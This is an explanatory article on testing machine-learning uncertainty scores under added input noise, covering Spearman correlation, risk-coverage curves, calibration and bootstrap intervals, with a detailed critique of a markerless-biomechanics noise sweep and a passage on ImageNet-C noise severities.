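# Testing whether uncertainty scores track errors when inputs are noisy

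## How a noise test of uncertainty scores works

Many machine-learning models give each prediction an uncertainty score, a number that is higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong. A confidence score runs in the opposite direction and is higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. Engineers use these scores to decide which predictions to act on and which to discard or pass to a person. For this to work, the predictions with the largest errors must have the highest uncertainty scores.

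How well an uncertainty score tracks errors can depend on the quality of the input. A score that works on clean photographs may fail on grainy ones, where errors are more common. A noise test checks for this by adding zero-mean Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve centred on zero) to the inputs in increasing amounts and checking each time how well the scores and errors agree. The standard deviation of the added noise is called the noise level, and the series of evaluations is called a noise sweep.

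An uncertainty score can agree with errors in several ways. It may rank well, so that within a set of inputs, higher scores go with bigger errors. It may respond to noise, so that scores rise overall as the inputs get worse. Or it may be calibrated, meaning that its size matches the observed error, so predictions given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A score can have one of these properties without the others, and a test of one is weak evidence about the others.

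### Where the scores come from

A classifier usually ends in a softmax layer, which turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one, one number per class. The largest of them, the top softmax probability, is a common confidence score, and subtracting it from one gives an uncertainty score. Entropy uses the whole list of probabilities:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, defines both measures. They can disagree. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have the same top value as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but with natural logarithms the entropies are 0.67 and 0.95.

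A model that predicts a continuous quantity (a regression model) has no class probabilities, so it needs a second output. One output gives the mean μ, which is the prediction itself, and the other gives a variance σ². Training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for a true value y is, up to constants,

log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ².

There is no label for σ², so the network learns it indirectly through the loss. A large error makes the second term large unless σ² is also large, while the first term increases with σ². For a given error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. Because individual errors are unknown in advance, the network can learn only the average squared error of similar inputs.

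Two other common scores measure disagreement between predictions for the same input. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random part of a network's internal activations to zero. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on at test time, runs the same input through the network many times and takes the variance of the outputs. A deep ensemble measures the spread across the outputs of several networks, typically five, with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Valdenegro-Toro considers ensembles a very strong baseline, but they require training and running every network.

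Researchers also classify uncertainty by its cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as slight differences between repeated ruler readings, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more data reduces. A predicted variance is meant to estimate the aleatoric part, and the spread of an ensemble or of dropout passes is meant to estimate the epistemic part. If each member of an ensemble predicts a mean and a variance, the total variance is the average of the predicted variances (the aleatoric part) plus the variance of the predicted means (the epistemic part). For example, three members with means of 10, 12 and 14 and a variance of 4 each give an aleatoric part of 4 and an epistemic part of 2.67.

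Added noise can fall on both sides of this division. Sensor noise is a standard source of aleatoric uncertainty, but if a network was trained on clean data, a noisy input also differs from its training data. Valdenegro-Toro points out that a model learns its aleatoric estimate from the training data, so there is no reason to expect the estimate to hold outside that data. The predicted variance may therefore stay flat as the noise increases and the errors grow.

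### The sweep

The procedure itself is short.

1. Choose the noise levels in the units of the data, with zero among them as a baseline. Pace, De Nunzio and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Mapping from 3D Keypoints to Anatomical Landmarks for Markerless Biomechanics*, tested a network that converts 20 points on a moving body into 43 anatomical landmarks, so they worked in millimetres, with eight levels from 0 to 30 mm.
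2. For every test input, draw noise with that standard deviation and add it. Each coordinate, pixel or feature gets its own independent draw.
3. Run the trained model on the noisy input. The weights stay as they were, and so does the label. The body has not moved; only the measurement of it has become worse.
4. Record the error and the score for each input, as a pair. Averages per noise level are not enough to test ranking.
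5. Repeat with different random seeds, to see how much of any change comes from one particular draw.

The definition of error depends on the task. Pace and colleagues measure the error in a video frame as the average distance between predicted and true landmarks. They compare this with a single uncertainty score for the frame, which they get by computing the variance of each landmark coordinate across 50 dropout passes and averaging over all landmarks and coordinates.

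Several seemingly minor choices change what such a test measures, including whether noise is added before or after the inputs are normalised. Most networks receive normalised inputs, meaning that software has subtracted the average from each raw value and divided by the standard deviation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, noise of 0.1 added before normalisation becomes 0.4 in normalised units, while noise of 0.1 added afterwards stays at 0.1. Two studies could therefore both report a noise level of 0.1 but use noise that differs by a factor of four. In tables of mixed measurements, the choice also affects how noise is distributed across features. Noise added after normalisation is proportional to each feature's spread. Adding the same level of noise to every raw feature overwhelms those with a small range and barely affects those with a large one.

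Clipping the noisy inputs also changes the test. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (Bramlage and Curio, 2025) used seven noise levels from 0.01 to 0.5 and clipped the noisy inputs to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping keeps the pixel values valid, but the noise no longer averages zero and is weaker than its stated level. For example, after noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to a black pixel (value 0) and the result is clipped, the pixel's value averages about 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Dark areas become brighter and bright areas become darker, so at the highest noise levels the image loses contrast as well as becoming grainier.

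Tests also differ in the noise used during training. *DnNP* (2026) studies neural processes, which are models that predict a whole function from a handful of observed points. It trains a separate model at each of five noise levels and tests each model at the level used in its training. This measures how well a model handles noise it was trained on. Pace and colleagues add noise only at test time, which measures how well a model handles noise that was absent from training. Results from the two designs are not comparable, even at the same noise level. The training noise may not need to match the test noise exactly. In one *DnNP* experiment with a true noise level of 0.3, training with an assumed level anywhere from half to double that value changed the root-mean-square error only from 0.363 to 0.406.

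Some experiments change the procedure more deeply. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) is about finding the object in an image that a phrase describes. Its noise experiment keeps the predictions made from the clean inputs and gives the noisy versions only to the uncertainty estimator. Epistemic uncertainty rose consistently under every type of noise. This design isolates the estimator, but it also prevents the noise from affecting the predictions. The rise is therefore evidence that the score responds to noise, but it doesn't show whether the score tracks the errors that noise causes.

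### Ranks and their correlation

A sweep leaves the tester with a long list of scores and errors. The usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation: sort the scores and number them from smallest to largest, do the same with the errors, and compute the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Xiong, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, write it as the covariance of the ranks divided by the product of their standard deviations. Without ties this simplifies to

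ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of predictions and d is the difference between a prediction's score rank and its error rank. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

The test uses ranks because scores from different methods have no common scale. The entropy of a three-class prediction cannot exceed 1.1, whereas a dropout variance for body landmarks is measured in square millimetres and has no upper limit. Pace and colleagues state that they do not interpret the absolute size of their scores.

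Five predictions are enough to see the arithmetic.

| Prediction | Score | Error | Score rank | Error rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0.4 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 0.5 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If the scores are standard deviations, squaring them to get variances doesn't change their ranks, so ρ is still 0.8. The ordinary correlation on the raw values would fall from 0.82 to 0.79, even though squaring adds no information.

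Even a correct uncertainty score would have a Spearman correlation with the errors below 1, because it gives the typical size of an error, not the size of each individual error. A correlation of 0.8 is therefore less than 0.2 below what a correct score would achieve. Xiong and colleagues advise against using Spearman correlation for uncertainty at all, partly because inputs with nearly identical scores can have very different errors.

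When a test uses several noise levels, the correlation between score and error depends on which predictions are included. A within-level correlation uses the inputs at one noise level. A pooled correlation uses all inputs at all levels, and it can be high just because the score separates noisier inputs from cleaner ones. For example, if there are two noise levels with five predictions each, and every score and error at the higher level exceeds all those at the lower level, the pooled correlation is 0.76 even when the correlation within each level is exactly zero. An across-level correlation uses only the average score and average error at each level, so it is even less sensitive to how the score orders individual inputs. It equals 1 whenever both averages rise with each increase in noise, however badly the score orders those inputs.

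Across-level figures are still useful because they show whether the score responds to noise at all, which is not guaranteed. *Efficient Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration via Variance-Based Smoothing* (2025) bases its score on how much a network's predictions from different patches of one input disagree. The score rose steadily with noise on a set of radio signals, but on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, it fell before rising again as Gaussian noise increased. Slightly noisy recordings therefore got lower uncertainty scores than clean ones.

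### Withholding the least certain predictions

The risk-coverage curve measures the benefit of using an uncertainty score more directly than a correlation does. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) pairs a classifier with a selection function that equals 1 when the system gives its prediction and 0 when it abstains. The curve plots selective risk, which is the average error among the predictions kept, against coverage, which is the share of predictions kept. *SelectiveNet* (2019) extends these definitions to regression, where the error is a distance instead of a right or wrong answer.

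In a noise test the selection function is simply a threshold on the score. To get the selective risk at 40% coverage, keep the 40% of predictions with the lowest scores and average their errors. Doing this for the five predictions above gives the third column here:

| Coverage | Kept by the score | Selective risk | Kept by the oracle | Oracle's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | 2 | A | 2 |
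| 40% | A, B | 3.5 | A, C | 3 |
| 60% | A, B, C | 3.67 | A, B, C | 3.67 |
| 80% | A, B, C, D | 5.75 | A, B, C, E | 5 |
| 100% | all | 6.4 | all | 6.4 |

The oracle is a hypothetical score that orders predictions by their true error. It requires the correct answers, so nobody can use it in practice, but in a test it gives the lowest curve that any score could reach with this model. The score being tested puts B before C, so its error at 40% coverage is half a unit higher than the oracle's. At 60% coverage, both are included, so their order no longer matters and the curves meet.

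The curves must also meet at the right-hand end, which is full coverage. There, as *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes, selective risk is the model's ordinary average error, and no score can change it. In a sweep, noise raises this end because the model gets worse. A higher risk at 40% coverage under heavy noise may therefore reflect a worse model, a worse score or both, and only the comparison with the oracle at the same noise level helps to separate them. Withholding more does not always lower the risk. If D had received the lowest score of the five, selective risk at 20% coverage would be 12, nearly double the average for all five.

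Some fields plot the same curve against the share of predictions removed and call it a sparsification curve or a confidence curve. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, or by the area between it and the oracle's curve.

The failure AUROC is another measure of ranking, used for predictions that are either right or wrong. *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. In regression, the tester first has to decide how large an error counts as a failure, and the result depends on that threshold. If errors above 8 count as failures in the example, the failures are D and E. Both have higher uncertainty scores than all the others, so the failure AUROC is 1. If errors above 4.5 count as failures, B is also a failure. The failure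 then has the higher score in five of the six pairs of a failure and a success, so the failure AUROC drops to 0.83.

### Calibration

Every result in the two tables depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying all five scores by ten leaves the results unchanged, but scores that were plausible as standard deviations may become absurdly large. Such a change destroys calibration, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) define for classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: among all predictions with confidence p, the share of correct ones should be p. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct.

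Real test sets rarely contain many predictions with precisely the same confidence, so testers group them into bins, say one bin for confidences between 0.8 and 0.9. Expected calibration error is then

ECE = Σ (n_m/n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total, and accuracy and confidence are averages within the bin. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) walks through the same formula in its introduction to the subject. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions fall in a bin with average confidence 0.9 and 45 of them are right, which is an accuracy of 0.75. The other 40 have average confidence 0.6 and 26 are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The absolute value hides the direction: the first bin is overconfident and the second slightly underconfident.

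Regression needs a different check, because a continuous prediction is almost never exactly right. Xiong and colleagues compare predicted and observed frequencies. 10% of the true values should fall below the 10th percentile of their predicted distributions, 20% below the 20th, and so on. A cruder version for Gaussian predictions is to check that about 68% of the true values lie within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean.

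A well-calibrated score can still be poor at ranking predictions by their chance of error. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8 has an expected calibration error of zero, but its score is useless for choosing which predictions to withhold. A score can also change in the right direction under noise without staying calibrated. If noise lowers a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 60% and its average confidence from 90% to 80%, confidence has fallen only a third as much as accuracy, and the classifier is overconfident by 20 points.

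### Noise that produces the score

Noise can also produce an uncertainty score, as well as test one that came from elsewhere. This approach disturbs the network slightly and repeatedly, and treats a large variance in the outputs as a sign of uncertainty. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression* (Mi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) does this with networks that were not built to report uncertainty. Its "infer-noise" method injects Gaussian noise at a chosen layer, in some runs immediately after the input, and takes the variance of the outputs over 2 to 32 passes. The prediction still comes from the undisturbed network.

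Why should the variance say anything about error? Let Z be the disturbed output, Y the truth, and C the distance between the average of Z and Y. The distance from Z to Y is at most the distance from Z to its own average, plus C. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable strays far from its average, then gives, for any margin t greater than C,

P(|Z − Y| ≥ t) ≤ Var(Z)/(t − C)².

A small variance therefore guarantees that large errors are rare, provided C is small. Mi and colleagues require "tolerable" noise because noise that badly degrades the prediction increases C and loosens the bound. But C is the unknown error of the averaged output, so in practice they drop it and use the variance alone, which doesn't guarantee that large errors are rare and doesn't always track error. With 32 passes, the correlation between variance and error per image was 0.78 for one network that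 sharpens low-resolution pictures and 0.06 for another of the same kind.

Other versions put the noise elsewhere. *Uncertainty Quantification With Noise Injection in Neural Networks* (Yuan, Li and Kuruoglu, 2025) adds it to the network's weights during both training and testing, and its strength can be learned in training. The paper also separately tests a range of input noise levels on an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. *Uncertainty-aware Multi-fidelity Closure via Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) adds 5 to 20% noise to the input of a model that corrects fluid simulations that use little compute, to widen uncertainty bands that were too narrow. The wider bands covered the true trajectories better, but the prediction here also comes from the noisy input, and it drifted from the truth as the noise grew. The model was still overconfident at 5% noise, and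 the bands were too wide at 20%.

A noise test is partly circular when the same kind of noise is used to compute the score and to test it. Suppose the score is the standard deviation of the outputs under small Gaussian input noise. At an input where the output changes by 3 for each unit of change in the input, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a score of 0.3. At another input, where the output changes by only 0.5 per unit, the score is 0.05. If a sweep then adds test noise of the same size to both inputs, the output errors it introduces have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.05, which equal the scores. The test therefore produces some correlation between score and error however well the model has learned its task.

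The circularity is only partial, because the test noise is not the only source of error. If the model is wrong by 2 at the second input before noise is added, the score of 0.05 does not reflect that error. Such errors dominate at low noise levels, but the added noise causes most of the error at high levels, so the test's construction alone would make the within-level correlation rise with the noise level. Tuning can add to the effect. Mi and colleagues note that one can adjust the noise strength to increase the score's correlation with error, and using the same data for the adjustment and the test will overstate how well the method works. The circularity is weaker for Monte Carlo dropout, because its noise switches off activations inside the network and has no simple relation to Gaussian noise on the input. For scores that do come from input noise, the reliable evidence is the correlation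 at noise level zero and tests that use another disturbance, such as blur or missing values.

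## Body landmarks predicted from noisy joint positions

Pace and colleagues combined a noise sweep, Spearman correlation and a risk-coverage curve in a biomechanics experiment. Clinics and sports laboratories increasingly measure movement from ordinary video instead of fixing reflective markers to the body. Software estimates the 3D positions of the joints in every frame, then converts them into anatomical landmarks, the points that a musculoskeletal model needs to compute joint angles. Most pipelines treat the estimated positions as exact, so the user gets no warning when a particular frame is wrong. Published accuracy figures are little help. *Biomechanical Reconstruction with Confidence Intervals from Multiview Markerless Motion Capture* (2025) points out that they describe the average performance of one camera arrangement on one group of people, whereas the user needs to know how accurate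 a particular measurement of the next participant is.

### Results on clean data

The data come from *AMASS* (Mahmood, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2019), a large archive of human movement. It merges 15 collections of marker recordings by fitting the same adjustable 3D body model to all of them. The fitting procedure penalises abrupt changes of pose, which reduces jitter from the markers. The resulting joint positions are much cleaner than those from a video tracker, and Pace and colleagues acknowledge that their inputs contain relatively little observation noise.

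The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward from earlier steps. It maps the 20 joint positions in each frame to 43 landmarks, and its uncertainty score is the dropout variance.

On the test set, the Spearman correlation between the dropout score and the landmark error was about 0.63. For comparison, Shin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Everybody Tracking Every Body*, found a correlation of −0.434 between a video-based body tracker's confidence and its position error in each frame. That correlation is negative because higher confidence went with smaller error. The dropout score ranked errors better than the tracker's confidence did, but the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

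On the risk-coverage curve, the average error over all test frames was 25.51 mm. Among the 10% of frames with the lowest uncertainty scores, it was about 16.8 mm, which is 34% lower.

Pace and colleagues also tested whether the score can be used to detect severe failures, defined as frames with an average landmark error above 50 mm. The failure AUROC was high, at 0.92, but the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) was only 0.39. Precision is the share of flagged frames that are failures, and recall is the share of all failures that are flagged. The PR-AUC is roughly the average precision as the threshold changes and recall rises from near zero to 100%.

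These two figures are compatible because failures are rare. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 frames are failures, and that a threshold flags 75% of the failures and 10% of the good frames. That is 375 failures and 950 good frames, so only 28% of the flagged frames are failures. The failure AUROC doesn't reflect this because it compares one failure with one success at a time, regardless of how many there are of each.

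A random score always has a failure AUROC of 0.5, but Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that its PR-AUC equals the share of positives, which here are failures. A PR-AUC of 0.39 is nearly eight times this baseline if 5% of frames are failures, but only about double if 20% are. Either way, the uncertainty score suits a filter where losing good frames is acceptable. It suits an alarm less well, because a person checking every flagged frame may spend most of the time on frames with little wrong.

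### The cost of adding the score

Both averages used to calculate the 34% reduction come from the network that produces the uncertainty scores. Pace and colleagues also trained a network without uncertainty outputs, and its average error over all frames was 21.14 mm. The network with uncertainty outputs had an average error 4.37 mm higher, an increase of about a fifth.

Compared with the plain network, withholding 90% of the frames lowers the error from 21.14 to 16.8 mm, a reduction of 21% rather than 34%. The error curve drops below 21.14 mm somewhere between full coverage and 10% coverage. Until enough frames are withheld to reach that point, a user who cares about average error would do better to run the plain network and keep every frame.

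One way around this is to run both networks, taking the predictions from the plain one and the uncertainty scores from the other. It is unclear whether this would work, because the correlation of 0.63 is between the scoring network's scores and its own errors, and the plain network may make its large errors on different frames.

One of two plausible causes for the loss of accuracy is that Pace and colleagues switched dropout on only at evaluation. A network trained without dropout has not learned to cope with missing activations. *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2019) proposed evaluation-only dropout for existing networks that take a lot of computation to retrain, with the dropout rate chosen after training. *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Fumera and Roli, 2023) later compared this method with dropout used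 in both training and evaluation.

They found that it can work, but that the variance usually has the wrong size. At a high dropout rate the predictions deteriorate, and at a very low one the outputs hardly vary, so the variance comes out far too small. Their remedy is to multiply every variance by a constant:

C = (1/N) Σ (squared error / variance)

where the sum runs over N validation examples. If squared errors average 50 times the variance, C is 50. On eight small regression data sets, the rescaled variances were often well calibrated. Counting people in surveillance images was harder. The error rose so steeply with the dropout rate that Ledda and colleagues had to keep the rate between 0.001 and 0.01. Even after rescaling, the observed frequencies differed from the stated ones by more than 0.3 on average in most cases.

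Pace and colleagues' correlation and risk-coverage curve depend only on the order of the scores, so a dropout variance of the wrong size does not affect them. But its square root cannot then be read as an expected error in millimetres.

The other plausible cause is the loss function that trains a variance output. The Gaussian negative log-likelihood divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so an example with a predicted standard deviation of 20 mm has a quarter of the weight of one with 10 mm. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) describes how a network that fits some examples badly can lower its loss by predicting a large variance for them. The large variance shrinks the gradient that would improve the fit, so those examples have less and less influence on training. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural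 Networks* (2022) proposes that a model that predicts a mean and a variance should have a mean squared error no higher than the same model trained to predict the mean alone. This comparison belongs next to any risk-coverage curve, because the curve alone cannot show how much accuracy was lost by training the model to predict variance.

### Was the uncertainty all epistemic?

Pace and colleagues also combined the dropout variance with a predicted variance meant to capture observation noise. This ranked errors hardly better than dropout alone. They conclude that the failures come mainly from the model's limits, not from noise in the inputs.

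The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a sum of two variances follows whichever is larger. If the dropout variances range from 100 to 1,000 mm² across frames and the predicted variances only from 5 to 20 mm², the total will order the frames almost exactly as dropout does, however well or badly the predicted variance tracks the error. Ledda and colleagues showed that the size of the dropout variance depends on the dropout rate, so a different rate could change how much the predicted variance contributes.

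The clean inputs are a second reason for caution, and one that Pace and colleagues raise themselves. A network cannot learn much about observation noise from data that contain little of it. Their finding may well hold for AMASS and fail for joint positions from a real video tracker. (Which kind of score ought to rise when inputs get noisier is easier to study with simulated data, where the true uncertainty is known.)

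### The noise sweep

For the sweep, Pace and colleagues used the validation set instead of the test set. The main results were:

| Measure | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean landmark error | 25.70 mm without noise, 29.45 mm at the 30 mm level | up 15% |
| Spearman correlation of score and error | between 0.592 and 0.597 throughout, 0.593 at the 30 mm level | at most 0.005 |
| Failure AUROC for errors above 50 mm | 0.899 without noise, 0.896 at the 30 mm level | down 0.003 |

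The risk-coverage curves moved up as the noise increased but kept their shape. Pace and colleagues read this as evidence that the score is robust and keeps its ranking even when the inputs are "substantially corrupted".

The correlation was stable, moving by 0.005 over the whole sweep, while it differed by about 0.03 between the validation and test sets, both without added noise. But this stability is impressive only if the noise made the predictions much worse, and it did not. Noise with a standard deviation of 30 mm in each of three coordinates moves a joint by 48 mm on average, yet the average landmark error rose by less than 4 mm.

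Averaging probably explains most of the difference. The network receives 20 joints in many successive frames, and if each coordinate in each frame gets its own random error, these errors largely cancel. The average of 25 independent errors with a standard deviation of 30 mm has a standard deviation of 6 mm. An LSTM can do something similar to averaging.

If little of the noise reaches the output, the scores and errors at 30 mm are mostly the same as at zero, so their correlation should change little. The sweep therefore supports only the claim that the ranking holds under noise the network can mostly filter out, which is narrower than the claim Pace and colleagues make.

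Errors in real joint positions are comparable in size to the noise in the sweep, but they are harder to filter because they persist across frames. *The accuracy of several pose estimation methods for 3D joint centre localisation* compared three video-based methods with marker-based capture and found systematic differences of roughly 30 to 50 mm at the hip and knee, which push a joint the same way in frame after frame. Shin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the joint rotations of a video tracker. Over 180,931 frames, about 49% of the rotation error was a constant offset within a stretch of video, and the correlation between the errors of neighbouring frames was 0.826.

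Averaging over frames does not remove such errors. If the correlation between frames fades geometrically from 0.826 as they get further apart, averaging 25 frames reduces a standard deviation of 30 mm to about 17 mm, rather than the 6 mm expected if the errors were independent. A constant offset does not shrink at all. Zeng et al. (2021), who built *SmoothNet* to steady the output of body trackers, similarly note that a simple filter easily removes sudden jitter, but that long-lasting jitter is hard to separate from a real bias in the position.

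A harder version of the test would draw one random offset per joint and hold it for the whole sequence. Raising the independent noise until the error doubles would also help, though 100 mm of jitter from frame to frame is unlike that of any real tracker. Correlating the score with the increase in each frame's error over its noise-free value would separate the errors caused by the noise from those the network was already making.

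Pace and colleagues also state in their abstract that the ranking stays stable when joints are missing, but they report no results for this. Testing it would have been useful, because a joint blocked by another person or a piece of furniture stays hidden for many frames, and the network cannot make up for the gap by averaging over time.

### Why a million frames are not a million tests

A sweep over motion data produces so many pairs of score and error that the correlations look very precise. AMASS, which Mahmood and colleagues published in 2019, contained 42 hours of movement from only 346 people, or 4.5 million frames at 30 frames a second. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same pose, so their errors and scores are nearly the same too, and a thousand frames of one person walking are closer to one independent observation than to a thousand.

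The effect on an average is easy to calculate. If a sequence has m frames and the errors of any two of them have correlation r, then the variance of the average over the sequence is

1 + (m − 1)r

times what it would be for independent frames. With 300 frames and a correlation of only 0.1, this is 30.9, so the standard error is 5.6 times as large as the usual formula gives. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions may concern one passage of text. Its corrected standard errors were up to three times as large as the uncorrected ones.

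There is no equally simple formula for a rank correlation, but the bootstrap works. It estimates how much a result depends on the particular sample by drawing new samples from the data, with replacement, and recomputing the result on each. The important point is to draw whole people or whole sequences and not single frames. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) did this for correlations between language-model measurements, drawing the original test examples together with all the altered versions of each. For a noise sweep the steps would be:

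1. Draw as many people from the test set as it contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all frames of each person drawn, at every noise level.
3. Compute the correlation at each noise level, and the difference between the highest level and zero.
4. Repeat this perhaps a thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each result as a 95% interval.

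Each draw should include the same people at every noise level, because the levels share their underlying frames. If a person's movements are easy to rank at zero noise, they will probably be easy to rank at 30 mm. The difference between two levels can therefore be estimated quite precisely even when each correlation is not. A claim of robustness should be based on the interval for this difference.

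Resampling people estimates how the score would do on new people, which is what a clinic wants to know. If we resample sequences instead, the estimate applies only to new recordings of people much like these, and the intervals are too narrow when one person contributes many sequences.

The method works less well when some people contribute far more data than others. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, notes that the bootstrap samples then vary greatly in size, depending on how often the largest groups appear, and resemble the real sample less closely. This is a concern in an archive merged from 15 collections, so it is worth checking the full distribution of bootstrap results before relying on two of its percentiles. The failure AUROC needs the same treatment. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, on blood tests in pigs, develops bootstrap intervals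 for the AUROC because researchers in that field usually ignore the correlation between repeated tests of the same animal.

### Ranking errors or detecting noise

Pace and colleagues computed a separate correlation within each noise level of their sweep. Their table does not show whether the average score rose with the noise. Two small invented data sets show why that matters.

Each has the same eight predictions and differs only in its uncertainty scores. Four predictions are at low noise, with errors from 1 to 4, and four are at high noise, with errors from 5 to 8.

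| Noise | Error | Noise detector's score | Ranker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Low | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Low | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| High | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| High | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| High | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| High | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The noise detector gives every high-noise prediction a higher score than every low-noise one, but within each noise level its scores are unrelated to the errors. The ranker ranks the predictions perfectly by error within each level, but its average score rises only from 4 to 5 between low and high noise, while the average error rises from 2.5 to 6.5.

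| Correlation between score and error | Noise detector | Ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Within each level | 0 | 1 |
| Pooled over all eight | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Across the two level averages | 1 | 1 |

The pooled correlations are similar, and the higher one belongs to the score that cannot rank anything within a level. A pooled correlation of about 0.7 is therefore not enough to identify which kind of score produced it. Neither is the across-level correlation, which is 1 for both.

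Suppose an engineer sets a threshold that keeps the better-scoring half of the low-noise predictions, and then the inputs become noisy. With the noise detector, the threshold now rejects every prediction, while with the ranker it still keeps half of them, and their average error rises from 1.5 to 5.5. Drawing a separate risk-coverage curve for each noise level hides this problem, because fixing the coverage means choosing a new threshold for each level.

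The within-level correlation cannot reveal the problem, because it can stay constant through a noise sweep whether the scores rise, stay the same or fall. If the ranker's scores were 1, 3, 5 and 7 at both low and high noise, both within-level correlations would still be 1. They would also be 1 if the scores fell from 5, 6, 7 and 8 at low noise to 1, 2, 3 and 4 at high noise, although the pooled correlation would then be −0.52.

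The relation between the three correlations has a formula, which Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, worked out for medical data with repeated measurements of the same patients. With noise levels in place of patients, it is approximately

pooled = A√(s·e) + W√((1 − s)(1 − e))

where A is the across-level correlation and W the within-level one. The weights depend on s, the share of the variance in the scores' ranks that lies between the levels, and e, the same share for the errors. In the example, e is 0.76. The noise detector also has an s of 0.76, so its pooled correlation is 1 × 0.76 plus nothing. For the ranker, s is only 0.05, and the two terms are 0.19 and 0.48, which add up to 0.67.

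The formula also shows why pooling frames across noise levels would not have helped in the sweep by Pace and colleagues. Errors vary widely between frames at any noise level. Some exceed 50 mm, while the most certain tenth of frames average about 17 mm. If the standard deviation of the errors within a level is, say, 12 mm, then a shift of 3.75 mm between no noise and the highest level accounts for only about 2% of the variance when those two levels are pooled. A score that only identified the noise level would then have a pooled correlation with error of at most about 0.15. The pooled correlation would therefore stay close to the within-level correlation for almost any response to the noise.

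The correlation of 0.63 on the test set pools frames from many movements. Part of it may come from differences between people or recordings, such as a higher score for a cartwheel than for a slow walk. Those differences help in choosing between recordings but not in finding the bad frames within one. Tu and colleagues' within-cluster correlation, with each sequence as a cluster, would measure how well the score ranks frames within a sequence, which is the use Pace and colleagues recommend.

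Reporting the average uncertainty score next to the average error at each noise level would be a simple way to supply the missing information about noise. If the dropout variance stayed flat from 0 to 30 mm, that would be a minor fault in this sweep, where the error rose by only 15%. It would be a serious fault with offsets that the network cannot filter out, because frames with much larger errors would still pass a threshold set on clean recordings.

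## Image classifiers under graded corruption

The noise in the motion-capture sweep raised the average error by only 15%, so the uncertainty score had little change to track. Image classifiers allow a harder test, because strong corruption can halve their accuracy. Most researchers who run this test use the same set of corruptions, so their results are easier to compare.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced these corruptions in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption, at five severities each, to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, contains 75 corrupted versions of each image. The three noise types are Gaussian noise, shot noise (which comes from light arriving in discrete particles) and impulse noise (which sets scattered pixels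 to extreme values). The other types include blur, weather such as fog and snow, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. They asked researchers not to train on the 15 types and supplied four extra types for development. They also made smaller versions of the dataset, including one for CIFAR-10.

A severity is a label from 1 to 5, and the noise level behind it depends on the image size. yamle, a software library that adapts the original code, lists these standard deviations for pixel values between 0 and 1:

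| Image size | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 64 pixels wide | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 32 pixels wide (CIFAR) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

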